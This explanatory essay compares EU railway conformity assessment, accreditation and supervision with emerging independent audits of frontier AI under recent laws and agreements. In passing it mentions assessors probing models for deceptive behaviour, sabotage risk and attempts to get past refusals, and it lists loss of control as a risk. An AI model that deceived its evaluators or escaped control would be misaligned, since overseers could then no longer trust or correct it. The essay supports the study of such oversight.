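# Accrediting, separating and holding liable the independent assessors of frontier AI: what rail certification shows

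## What do independent assessors do on a railway?

In an independent assessment, someone outside a project examines a system and reports a judgement on it before other people have to depend on it. EU law has required this on railways since the 1990s. A company that wants to run a new type of train or switch on new signalling must first show the design and safety evidence to assessors who had no part in producing them. Laws and agreements from 2025 and 2026 also call for outside assessment of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Rail has the longer record, with detailed public rules and public reports on some failures of assessed systems.

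### The reasons for an outside check

Much of the need for independent assessors comes from software. On lines with the radio-based version of the European Train Control System (ETCS), computers at a control centre send each train a movement authority, which is permission to travel along a stretch of track, with the speeds that apply there. The driver reads it from a screen in the cab, and equipment on the train enforces the limit. These lines need no signals beside the track. If the computers send the wrong speed, the driver may have only a printed weekly notice to check it against.

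The UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), in *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), explained that engineers cannot practicably test such software with every combination of variables, so the European standard for railway software, EN 50128, prescribes a way of working. Engineers turn the client's needs into a requirements specification, the specification into a software design and the design into code, checking each product against the one before. They then test the finished code against the same documents in reverse order, ending with the original requirements. Confidence in the system depends on their doing all this properly. A team that has misread a requirement may well misread it again when checking its own work, which is a good reason to bring in second "pairs of eyes", as Jovicic (2022) called them in *Clarification Note on the acceptance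 by a NoBo of the results*, a guidance document from the EU Agency for Railways.

Trade is the other reason. The main law is the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/797* (2016), on the interoperability of the rail system. It forbids member states from requiring a manufacturer or railway to repeat checks already done under the EU procedure. One set of checks can therefore give access to the whole European market, provided that every state can trust the assessors.

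### Four kinds of assessor

The EU's binding technical rules for trains, track, power supply and signalling are called technical specifications for interoperability (TSIs). At least one TSI covers each major part, or subsystem, of the railway. Some of the assessors below check against the TSIs and others against different rules. All of them work for the applicant (the railway company or manufacturer that needs an assessment to put something into service) or for the applicant's supplier.

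| Assessor | What it examines | Against what rules | What it issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notified body (NoBo) | Whether a subsystem meets the EU's technical rules | TSIs | Certificate of verification, with intermediate statements along the way |
| Designated body (DeBo) | Whether a subsystem meets one country's own rules | National rules that the state has notified to the EU | Certificate for the national rules |
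| Assessment body (AsBo) | Whether the applicant found and controlled the risks of a change | Regulation 402/2013 on risk assessment | Safety assessment report |
| Independent safety assessor (ISA) | Whether the safety argument and the development process are sound | Railway standards EN 50126, EN 50128 and EN 50129 | Assessment report with findings |

A NoBo mostly compares a contractor's evidence with the requirements of the TSI. Cuesta and Krasicki (2022), who work for the French notified body Certifer, described the process for contractors on a new line through the Baltic states in *Introduction to Notified Body (NoBo) Application and Assessment Rail Baltica*. The contractor fills in a table that lists the TSI clause by clause and, for each requirement, cites the document and paragraph that prove compliance. The NoBo sends back comments until all of them are resolved. It is not allowed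 to work from a sample, although it need not check identical designs one by one. During construction it checks as-built drawings, measurements and test results, and for some requirements it visits the site. It can issue an intermediate statement for one stage or one part, but it can issue the final certificate only after it has assessed the whole subsystem and found no non-conformity.

*The role of the Notified Body in the European rail industry* (Global Railway Review, 2007), by the president of the notified bodies' coordination group, notes that a NoBo may also make surprise visits and refuse a certificate. It must tell all other notified bodies which certificates applicants have requested, received and failed to get, the article adds. This would make it hard for an applicant to take a rejected design quietly to another NoBo.

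A DeBo does the same kind of work as a NoBo but checks against national rules. These apply, for instance, where a TSI leaves a point open or where a state has allowed a project to depart from a TSI. A state may appoint a NoBo as its DeBo, so that one organisation can carry out both checks.

The AsBo, by contrast, must judge risks that no rulebook lists. It checks whether the applicant searched for hazards systematically, turned them into safety requirements, gave each requirement to someone able to meet it and confirmed that they did. It also judges whether the results are good enough for the system to do its job safely. According to Jovicic, neither TSIs nor national rules cover most of the hazards that a change creates, especially those that arise where one subsystem meets another. Cuesta and Krasicki, whose employer sells certificates of compliance, likewise told their contractors that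 compliance with TSIs and national rules does not by itself ensure safety.

The ISA comes from engineering standards and the AsBo from EU law, but the two jobs overlap so much that people in the industry sometimes use the names interchangeably. The current signalling TSI, as rewritten by the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/693* (2026), largely merges the two jobs for ETCS. When a project follows the standards to meet the risk regulation, an AsBo with the right accreditation or recognition does the independent safety assessment, and the project does not hire a separate ISA. Great Britain has left this system. It replaced the TSIs with national notices that began as near copies, as the UK government (2025) explained in its signalling rules.

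### The hazard log, the safety case and the safety integrity level

Assessors spend much of their time on documents, and two matter most. One is the hazard log, a running list of what could go wrong and what the engineers have done about it. EN 50126 requires a project to keep one throughout the system's safety life. UNISIG's *ETCS Hazard Log* (2022) covers ETCS as a whole and runs to 279 pages. UNISIG is a working group of signalling manufacturers, including Alstom, Siemens and Hitachi. The group began the log in 2007 and gives each hazard a number. It closed hazard 16 in 2011 with a change to the ETCS specification, and in 2022 it was still adding entries, the latest of them hazard 132. Each line with ETCS also needs its own log.

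A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. EN 50129 provides for three sorts, which build on one another:

- A generic product safety case covers one reusable product, such as a computer that could serve in many signalling systems.
- A generic application safety case covers a set of products working together for one type of use.
- A specific application safety case covers one installation on one railway, in its design and then in its physical construction.

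The product safety case should set out the conditions under which the product meets its safety target. Whoever builds the product into a larger system has to satisfy those conditions, so a weak or missing product safety case can undermine a good safety case for the larger system.

Safety targets for electronic signalling start with a tolerable hazard rate, the highest acceptable rate of a given dangerous failure. For ETCS, that failure is letting a train exceed the safe speed or distance supplied to the system. UNISIG's 2005 safety requirements, quoted by RAIB, set a maximum of 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour per train. The European Commission's 2026 rules set the same total, split into 10⁻⁹ per hour for equipment on the train and 10⁻⁹ per hour for trackside equipment. They allow a less strict trackside figure if the service as a whole still meets its safety level.

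A limit of 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ per hour means one dangerous failure in 500 million hours of running. A railway with 1,000 trains, each running 5,000 hours a year, should expect about one such failure every hundred years if it only just meets the limit. UNISIG's *Safety Requirements for the Technical Interoperability of ETCS* (2023) applies the limit only to the equipment on one train and in the ETCS area that the train visits on a standard journey. It excludes outside causes, such as operating errors or something dragging beneath a train.

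No railway can confirm a rate like this by running trains and counting failures, since the count would take generations. Engineers can calculate how often hardware will fail at random. Design mistakes are harder to predict, because they are in every copy of the product from the first day but cause failures only in particular circumstances. The standards address this with the safety integrity level (SIL), a grade from 1 to 4 for how reliably a safety function must work, with 4 the strictest. Each grade sets requirements for how engineers specify, build and check the system. Under the UNISIG requirements that RAIB quoted, hazard rates below 10⁻⁹ per hour call for a SIL 4 process. A SIL 4 label therefore largely describes how people worked, which an assessor can examine long before anyone could observe the failure rate.

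A case from Wales shows how designers combine grades, and how the combination can fail. In 2011 Network Rail, which owns Britain's main rail infrastructure, brought a pilot ETCS system into full use on the Cambrian lines. The computer that sent movement authorities had to reach SIL 4. The sub-system that sent it temporary speed restrictions was designed only to SIL 2, so the supplier, Ansaldo STS, relied on a human check. After a restart, signallers compared the restrictions on their screen with a printed list before they let trains run. The check could work only if the screen got its data independently of the process that loaded the restrictions, but RAIB found that both depended on the same software. In October 2017 that software failed, and after a restart the control computer had no restrictions although the screen still displayed them. Four trains ran without the restrictions, one of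 them at 80 km/h where the limit was 30 km/h, but there was no accident.

### From design to permission

Suppose a company that owns railway lines in the EU wants to install the European Train Control System (ETCS) on one of them. Before inviting tenders for the trackside equipment, the company, known as the applicant, sends its plans to the EU Agency for Railways. The agency checks them against the technical specifications for interoperability (TSIs) and has two months to answer once it has all the information. The applicant then appoints its assessors. Under the European Parliament and Council directive, it chooses them itself, and the notified body (NoBo) works from the design stage through manufacture until acceptance.

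The applicant and its supplier write the safety case together. On the Cambrian lines, a joint team from Network Rail and Ansaldo STS issued the safety documents. The ISA, Lloyd's Register Rail, reviewed them and recorded findings, which are problems the assessed company must answer, and graded each by seriousness. Ansaldo STS had adapted the speed restriction sub-system from a French project, and the ISA raised a finding in the most serious category because it had seen no report of a full independent assessment of the French version. The ISA closed the finding after Ansaldo STS sent a review by the French railway SNCF. The ISA's role was advisory, and a panel of experts from the client, Network Rail, decided whether to accept the documents in light of the issues the ISA had identified.

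In the EU procedure, the NoBo and DeBo finish this work by issuing certificates, and the AsBo by issuing a report. They are not supposed to repeat one another's work. A NoBo must accept the results of an AsBo's assessment unless it can justify and document its doubts, which saves effort but leaves room for gaps between the roles. The applicant then signs two declarations. In the first, under the risk regulation, it declares that it has controlled all the hazards it identified to an acceptable level. In the second, it declares "on his sole responsibility", in the directive's words, that the subsystem has gone through the required checks and satisfies EU and national law. The assessors' certificates and reports support these declarations but do not make the assessors responsible for the system's safety.

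The applicant then asks the national safety authority, the public body that regulates railway safety in that country, for permission to operate. The application file contains the declarations, evidence that the new signalling is compatible with the railway around it and safely integrated into it, and the Agency's earlier approval. The authority has a month to ask for anything missing and at most four months from receiving all relevant information to decide. It checks that the file is complete, relevant and consistent but does not reassess the system, so it depends heavily on the assessors' work. If it refuses, it must give reasons, and the applicant can ask for a review and then appeal. Trains need a separate authorisation, from the Agency or in some cases from the national authority. The European Parliament and Council made the Agency take "full responsibility" for the authorisations it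 issues. The applicant still has duties after permission is granted, because signalling and trains must continue to meet the rules for as long as they are in use.

An assessor advises or certifies, and the authority grants permission. A separate accreditation body checks that assessors are competent and impartial for stated tasks. The French body COFRAC, for example, accredits Certifer. After something has gone wrong, an accident investigator examines it. RAIB does this independently of the safety authority and the police, to prevent future accidents. It found that both Network Rail and the ISA had reviewed the Cambrian design documents without noticing that a safety requirement lacked a clear definition. RAIB does not assign blame or determine liability, so this finding helps to explain how the fault got through but leaves open whether anyone should pay for it.

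## Who assesses frontier AI now, and what does the law require?

A law or an engineering standard defines each of the jobs that the NoBo, the AsBo and the ISA do on a railway, but the jobs of frontier AI assessors are not yet settled. Developers use "third-party assessment" for several kinds of work that need different skills and access. So a developer can truthfully report a third-party assessment even if nobody outside the company has examined the risks that worry its customers or a regulator.

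### Four kinds of assessment

Most outside assessors test the model itself. They might ask it questions that someone trying to make a biological weapon would need answered, have it try to break into a simulated company network, or try to persuade it to answer requests it would normally refuse. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic set up in 2023, distinguishes two uses of such testing in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). In "robustness" work, the assessor chooses its own methods to check the developer's safety conclusions. In "supplementation", the assessor provides expertise or extra staff for the developer's own assessment. An assessor in the second role is closer to a contractor than to an outside check, but readers of the published results may not be able to tell which role the assessor played.

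Other assessors check the tests that the developer has already run, which the Forum calls confirmation. They can do this in three ways:

- In replication, they run the developer's tests again, usually the ones with surprising results or results close to a danger threshold. They need nearly the same version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules. Even then the figures will vary somewhat, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time.
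- In a methodology review, they ask whether a test measures what the developer thinks it measures. A hacking exercise, for instance, may reward skill at puzzles more than the ability to attack a real network. A review on paper will miss mistakes that appear only when someone runs the test.
- In a holistic review, they follow the developer's argument from the test results to the decision to release the model, looking for weak inferences and unstated assumptions.

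A holistic review is close to what an ISA does with a railway safety case, and the Forum says such a review may take the form of safety case analysis.

A third job is to check whether the developer keeps its own promises. Large developers publish safety frameworks, which set out what abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do before a model reaches them. In *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Homewood and colleagues (2025) expected outside reviews to make companies follow their frameworks more closely and give outsiders more confidence. They also expected the reviews to cost money and pose risks to companies' reputations and information security. They sketched versions from "minimalist" to "comprehensive", which differ in who does the review, what the reviewers may see and how much the company publishes, among other things.

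A compliance review resembles the work of a NoBo, but a NoBo checks against EU rules, while the reviewer checks against a framework that the developer wrote and can change. The reviewer could therefore find full compliance with a framework that requires very little.

The broadest kind of assessment is an audit of the whole company. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed that auditors verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its systems and practices against outside standards, using "deep, secure access to non-public information". They argue for looking beyond the model because much of the risk lies elsewhere. An auditor who tests only the public product would miss the risk that thieves steal an unreleased model or that the developer uses a dangerous model internally.

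The proposal would have auditors cover four groups of risks: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, failures of information security, and harms that emerge between people and AI systems, such as emotional dependence. In the proposal's comparison with the latest 300 entries in a public database of AI incidents, these groups covered every entry except those that did not involve frontier AI or did not cause very significant harm. The audits would not cover slower changes, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI. According to the proposal, nobody was yet doing audits of this kind in December 2025.

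### Four levels of assurance

Two audits of the same company can differ greatly in how much the auditor takes on trust. Brundage and colleagues therefore proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that a reader can tell how much confidence an audit deserves:

- **AAL-1** matches the best work that assessors were doing when the paper appeared. The auditor relies heavily on information from the developer and can speak mainly about one particular system. The authors recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI.
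- **AAL-2** gives the auditor more non-public information and less need to rely on the developer's statements. The auditor also looks at risks across the company. The authors want the leading developers to reach this level soon.
- **AAL-3** has the auditor take still less for granted and check more claims directly, across the company's systems, processes and risks. The authors judged that this was not yet feasible, either technically or organisationally.
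- **AAL-4** would let the auditor rule out significant deception by the developer. This was not yet feasible either, and the authors call for research and pilot projects to make the top two levels possible.

An AAL grades the evidence behind an auditor's conclusions, not the engineering of a system as a railway's SIL does. An auditor can reach favorable or unfavorable conclusions at any level. A clean AAL-1 report might only mean that the developer's account was consistent, because an auditor at that level would probably have trouble noticing if the developer had left out something important.

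Some of Brundage's dozens of co-authors stand to gain from the idea. They work for METR, Apollo Research, UL Solutions and other organisations that assess AI or might want to, and more auditing would mean more work for those organisations. The paper notes that being listed as an author does not imply agreement with every claim. Still, the levels require the auditor to state how much it had to accept without checking, which a developer can easily leave out when it announces an "independent review".

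### The assessors and their access

The best-known assessors are small research groups and government institutes. METR, a nonprofit in California, measures the length and difficulty of the tasks AI agents can finish alone. Apollo Research, based in London, looks for deceptive behaviour in models. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models for their governments, in some cases before release. According to Brundage and colleagues, the two institutes found safety problems in their early tests, and developers then fixed them.

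Some outside work has gone beyond testing. In 2025 METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits. Outside reviewers also examined the safety work behind gpt-oss, a model OpenAI released for anyone to download. OpenAI and Anthropic have assessed each other's models too. Rival laboratories have the expertise, but they would be an odd choice as permanent inspectors of one another because they compete for the same customers.

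Accounting and cybersecurity firms are entering the market for AI assessment. One is Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm that sells accredited AI assurance. Its CEO, Desai (2026), described in *Schellman CEO* a joint offering by the accountants' body AICPA and the company AIUC. The offering combines an established examination of a company's data controls with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter. This may be useful to customers who buy AI agents, but it examines a product and its controls, so it may not cover a developer's most dangerous unreleased model.

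Brundage and colleagues surveyed practice up to December 2025 and found that most assessors of frontier AI could only send prompts to a model and read its answers, as any user can. A few, mostly government institutes, had also seen internal documents or the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it produces before answering. Very few could examine a model's inner workings. Assessors usually worked under one-off confidential contracts, and developers could influence the timing and scope of an assessment and what the assessors published. Many assessors depended on developers' goodwill for access, and some depended on it for money. Developers often updated a model without asking the assessors to test it again. Some system cards, the documents that developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks, did not name the assessors.

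A notified body (NoBo) is in a much stronger position than an AI assessor because the applicant needs its certificate. An AI assessor who asks for more and does not get it can usually only write a weaker report or withdraw.

Part of the difficulty is technical. An assessor wants to keep its test questions from the developer, who could otherwise train a model to pass them, and the developer wants to keep its code from the assessor. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot designed to meet both needs, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI, the institute where Brundage works, took part. The test was to run in an enclave, a sealed part of a computer, and only after both sides had approved the code and agreed who would receive the result. The developer could hide parts of its code, but those parts could call only functions from an approved list, none of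 which could reach the network. The assessor could therefore approve code it could not read, knowing that the code could not send the test questions out.

The engineers could not rebuild the whole model from publicly available components. Some of Google's proprietary code remained, and "not all code could be inspected or allowlisted". Flash-Lite is one of Google's smaller models, so the method would presumably be harder to apply to a leading one. For now, even a careful assessor has to trust the developer on some points, including when the developer cooperates.

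### The state laws

Until recently, outside assessment of frontier AI always depended on the developer's consent. Several laws and agreements now cover it, but their terms differ and many are voluntary.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Outside assessment |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Not compulsory; developers must describe their use of it |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025 and later amended; takes effect in January 2027 | Not compulsory; the audit duty in an earlier version is gone |
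| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July 2026; takes effect in January 2027 | Compulsory audit every year, from January 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Published in July 2025; developers choose whether to sign | Outside tests of a model, with exceptions |
| US executive order of June 2, 2026 | Issued; voluntary for developers | Government vetting before release |
| White House accord | Signed on September 29, 2026; voluntary | Outside audit of the developer's internal controls |
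| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts | Proposals in the US Congress | Government evaluations |

Illinois has gone furthest. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an audit of every "large frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold today, but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The law firm adds that the act applies to any developer whose models people in Illinois can use, wherever the company is based.

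The audit covers the developer's duties on catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The developer must publish a framework for managing such risks and follow it. It must also report on each new model at release, regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from its internal use of its models, and avoid materially false statements about any of these matters.

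The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with these duties, describe and explain any material departures, and assess the company's internal controls in detail. The report must also describe the audit's methods, list the people who worked on it, disclose their conflicts of interest and carry the lead auditor's signature. This amounts to a compliance review with part of an organisational audit added. The auditor does not have to test a model, and mainly assesses the developer against the framework that the developer wrote.

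The act also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors have a large body of such standards. The Frontier Model Forum wrote in 2025 that prescribed standards did not yet exist for frontier AI, and the audit duty begins in little more than a year. The first auditors will probably have to decide for themselves much of what a proper audit involves.

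The act requires the developer to let the auditor see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. But the developer may make the auditor read the material on its premises, and may forbid the auditor to take notes, make copies or remove anything. These restrictions are understandable for a company whose secrets are worth billions, but an auditor without notes would find it hard to show later how it reached its conclusions.

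Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general. Those officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact trade secrets and security details. The developer must explain its redactions as far as secrecy allows, but officials may still have to judge its compliance from a document it has edited. The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterwards.

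The Illinois audit happens once a year, regardless of what the developer releases in the meantime. Unlike a rail assessment, it is not a condition of release, so a bad report does not stop one. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Those sums are small for companies with revenue in the billions, so they may well worry more about the published findings than the fines.

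The California and New York laws follow the same template (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Levi, Ridgway and colleagues identify the yearly audit as the significant step Illinois took beyond them (*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). In California, a large developer's framework must explain how it uses outside parties to assess catastrophic risks. Its report on a new model must state how far outside evaluators were involved, but a developer that used none could say so and still comply.

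New York could have been first, since its legislature originally passed a similar audit duty. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that the duty was removed during months of negotiations in which industry had heavy influence. Other state measures, including California's SB 813 and AB 1405 and Virginia's HB 797, focus more on who may act as an assessor than on which developers need one.

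### The EU's code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce "systemic" risks. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois figure. Developers can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice. According to the Center for AI Safety's *EU Publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Code's Safety and Security chapter requires a structured risk assessment before major decisions such as a new release, with special attention to four kinds of risk: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

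An appendix to that chapter requires a developer that has signed to have qualified, independent evaluators test the model in addition to its own staff. The developer may skip the outside tests in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. The second is when the developer looked early for qualified evaluators and could not find any, although it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. With so few qualified assessors, developers may be able to use the second exception quite often. Rail law has no similar exception, so an applicant who cannot find a NoBo cannot get a certificate.

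The EU's code and the Illinois act each make up for some of the other's weaknesses. Under the code, outsiders examine a particular model before it reaches the market, but they need not check whether the company generally keeps its promises. In Illinois, the auditor looks at the company's promises and controls but might never run a test. The code also covers more kinds of harm. Brundage and colleagues compared the rules with their four groups of risks and judged that the code fully covers misuse, unintended behaviour and information security, and partly covers harms that emerge between people and AI. They found that the California and New York laws fully cover only information security and leave out those emergent harms. Signing is voluntary, however, and Meta declined when the code came out. A company that does not sign must still obey the AI Act, but it can propose its own way of doing so.

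### Federal measures in the United States

The federal government began by having its own officials test models. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that lets the government vet the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees, according to Newsday (2026). The order left the computing threshold to the director of the National Security Agency, Crowell & Moring note. Three months later the detailed framework was still confidential, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish it. Customers and other governments cannot tell which tests a model has passed, even if officials are testing models thoroughly.

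The White House accord followed on September 29. The six companies that signed were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. Its formal title refers to "super intelligence", the president's preferred name for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, set out the four layers of control that the companies agreed to:

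1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all the others and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

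Large companies organise their financial controls in much the same way. The outside assessor examines the developer's controls, a narrower task than judging whether the remaining risks are acceptable. The agreement is two pages long, including signatures, and Desai complains that it does not define who may do the assessment, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai's firm would gain from stricter definitions, but the complaint seems fair given how short the text is. The agreement also creates no legal duty. Mascellino reported that Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

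Congress is considering stronger measures, but none is law yet. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared three in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which comes closest to the permission a railway needs. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies, though most of its provisions would not take effect for 18 months.

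None of the three would override stronger state laws, so the Illinois audit could continue alongside any of them. Illinois would let a developer follow a federal measure instead of the state act only if officials find the two substantially equivalent. The Illinois General Assembly made independent outside audits one of the conditions, and evaluations by government staff might not meet that condition, however thorough they are.

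## Who decides that an assessor is fit to assess?

The companies that signed the White House accord promised outside assessment but did not settle who is qualified to do it. On EU railways, a NoBo cannot issue certificates until its own country has examined it and the other member states have had a chance to object. If the NoBo's work later falls short, that country must restrict, suspend or withdraw its permission.

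### The standards

International standards set out what makes an assessor competent, with a separate standard for each type of work. ISO/IEC 17020 is for bodies that inspect something and give a professional judgement, and EU law applies it to AsBos. ISO/IEC 17065 is for bodies that certify products, and accredited NoBos must meet it. Both standards cover general matters such as impartiality, records and staff competence, and neither is specific to railways. For example, certifiers of organic food in the EU also work to ISO/IEC 17065.

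The railway-specific requirements come from the European Union Agency for Railways' *Requirements for conformity assessment bodies seeking notification* (2022), a 72-page scheme that accredited NoBos must meet on top of the general standard. UKAS told British certifiers in its *Technical Bulletin ERA Monitoring Scheme* (2019) that the Agency had introduced the first version after monitoring how consistently member states checked their assessors. European co-operation for Accreditation, the network of national accreditation bodies, said the scheme was meant to make NoBos' performance more uniform and increase trust in their work, which suggests that the general standard had left too much room for differences between countries.

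The scheme sets minimum experience for each job within a NoBo. The person who decides whether to issue a certificate needs a relevant master's degree and six years of professional experience, a bachelor's degree and eight years, or vocational training and eleven years. This person must not have taken part in evaluating the product. An inspector needs three, five or eight years of experience in the technical area to be inspected, depending on education. New inspectors must also spend at least a year with a mentor, work on more than one project and pass a documented assessment at the end. Annexes list the subjects that staff must know, which for trains include braking, aerodynamics and fire safety.

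An accreditor can easily check a degree and six years of employment, but these are weak evidence that someone would notice a dangerous flaw. The mentoring year is better evidence, because an experienced inspector has watched the newcomer work. It would also be easier to copy for AI, because most organisations that test frontier models are only a few years old and a strict rule of six years in the field would exclude almost everyone. Even under the rail scheme, the decision maker's experience need only "preferably" relate to railways.

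### Examination and notification

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/797* (2016), each member state appoints a notifying authority to examine and monitor its rail assessors. The authority may leave this work to the national accreditation body but remains fully responsible for it.

The accreditor sends a small team with a lead assessor and technical experts. The team examines the candidate's procedures, staff competence, ownership and ability to carry out evaluations. The experts may also watch the candidate's staff on a job. Nobody who worked for the candidate in the previous two years may join the team, and the Agency considers it good practice to change the lead assessor and the experts for each new cycle. The Agency also wants the team to finish "in the shortest time and with the lowest cost", which could discourage a slow, suspicious look at the candidate's past work.

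A state can also recognise an assessor without accreditation. It must then send the other states documentary evidence of the assessor's competence and explain how it will monitor the assessor. The Agency's scheme is compulsory only for accreditation, but a state can choose to apply it to recognition too.

The country then notifies the Commission and the other member states, stating exactly what the assessor may do. For example, the Czech Office for Standards, Metrology and Testing's *Notification of a Body in the framework of a technical harmonization directive* (2025) covers Vyzkumny Ustav Zeleznicni, a railway research institute in Prague. It lists five product areas, the procedures the institute may use in each, and the EU acts it may certify against, including ten for on-board signalling and 17 for rolling stock. Customers can therefore check whether the institute may issue a particular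 certificate.

The Commission and the other states have two weeks to object to an accredited assessor and two months to object to one without accreditation. If nobody objects, the assessor can start work, and the Commission adds it to a public list. Two weeks is probably too short for another state to do more than read the paperwork, so the states rely heavily on one another's accreditors.

Some accreditations are much narrower. ENAC, the Spanish accreditor, first accredited the Madrid engineering firm Ardanuy Ingeniería for railway inspection in 2013. ENAC's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2025) for the firm covers only risk assessment under Regulation 402/2013, on several parts of the railway. It also lists the firm's inspection type as C, a category that concerns independence. The accreditation has no end date, but ENAC can change, suspend or withdraw it.

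### Supervision and withdrawal

The directive also sets rules for the authority that approves the assessors. Under Article 28, a notifying authority must:

- have no conflict of interest with the assessors and protect the objectivity of its own work;
- have different people examine an assessor and decide whether to notify it;
- not sell consultancy or do assessors' work commercially;
- keep what it learns confidential;
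- employ enough competent staff.

These rules matter because a country might be tempted to treat leniently an assessor that brings business to its industry, and because an authority that sold assessments would be judging its competitors.

Once an assessor is at work, it must tell the authority whenever it refuses, restricts, suspends or withdraws a certificate. If the authority learns that the assessor no longer meets the requirements or is neglecting its duties, it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the notification, depending on how serious the failure is. The authority must also make sure that another notified body takes over the assessor's files or that the authorities can still see them, because the evidence behind hundreds of certificates might otherwise be lost with the company that issued them.

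As a further check, Article 40 requires the European Commission to investigate every case in which it doubts a notified body's competence or someone else brings a doubt to its attention. If it finds that the body falls short, it asks the member state to correct the problem, if necessary by withdrawing the notification. The state decides whether to withdraw it, so the Commission's influence depends partly on the state's willingness to act against a company it has approved.

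The European Union Agency for Railways also audits NoBos. Its *Provisions on auditing notified conformity assessment bodies* (2022) describe the procedure for NoBos without accreditation. The Agency announces the visit in advance and conducts it with the national authority. Its auditors review documents, interview staff and may watch an assessment. They send a draft report within five working days of the closing meeting, and the NoBo and the authority then have ten working days to comment.

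The Agency classes a deficiency as major if it prevents the NoBo from doing its work effectively, and asks the member state to deal with it by an agreed date. It refers the matter to the Commission if the state disagrees or fails to act, or if the NoBo has not answered within three months. The Agency can therefore bypass a national authority that protects its own assessor, but the process is slow.

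In the decision that adopted the current scheme, the European Union Agency for Railways (2022) committed itself to auditing and inspecting all NoBos against it from January 2025, including accredited ones. Its *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2021* (2022) counted five NoBos audited in 2021. We would need the results of those audits, and of later ones, to know whether they removed bad assessors or improved mediocre ones. Medical devices offer better evidence, because the EU sharply tightened supervision in that sector after a scandal.

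### Medical devices after the PIP scandal

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone while it held a certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body. French regulators discovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants. Courts have spent years on whether TÜV Rheinland should pay. Governments also had to ask how well they had supervised notified bodies.

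In 2013 the Commission's Implementing Regulation 920/2013 introduced joint inspections, in which experts from the Commission and other member states joined the national authority when it examined a notified body. The same year, the Commission recommended that notified bodies visit manufacturers unannounced. The EU later wrote both practices into Regulation 2017/745, which requires an unannounced visit to each manufacturer at least once every five years.

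The number of notified bodies for medical devices fell from nearly 80 in 2012 to fewer than 60 in 2017. Authorities withdrew or narrowed some designations, and other bodies merged or gave up the work, so the fall is only a rough measure of how many were unfit. But it suggests that national authorities, working alone, had approved bodies that could not or would not satisfy outside inspectors.

The shortage came when every remaining body had to apply again under the 2017 regulation. Only about 20 had succeeded when it took effect in May 2021. By October 2022 there were 36, which had received 8,120 applications from manufacturers and issued 1,990 certificates. Many manufacturers had applied late or with incomplete files, but there were also too few assessors. In March 2023, with hospitals at risk of losing devices they relied on, the EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for the riskiest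 devices and the end of 2028 for others. It also made full re-examinations of notified bodies less frequent, partly to free their staff for certification. By 2025 there were around 50 notified bodies.

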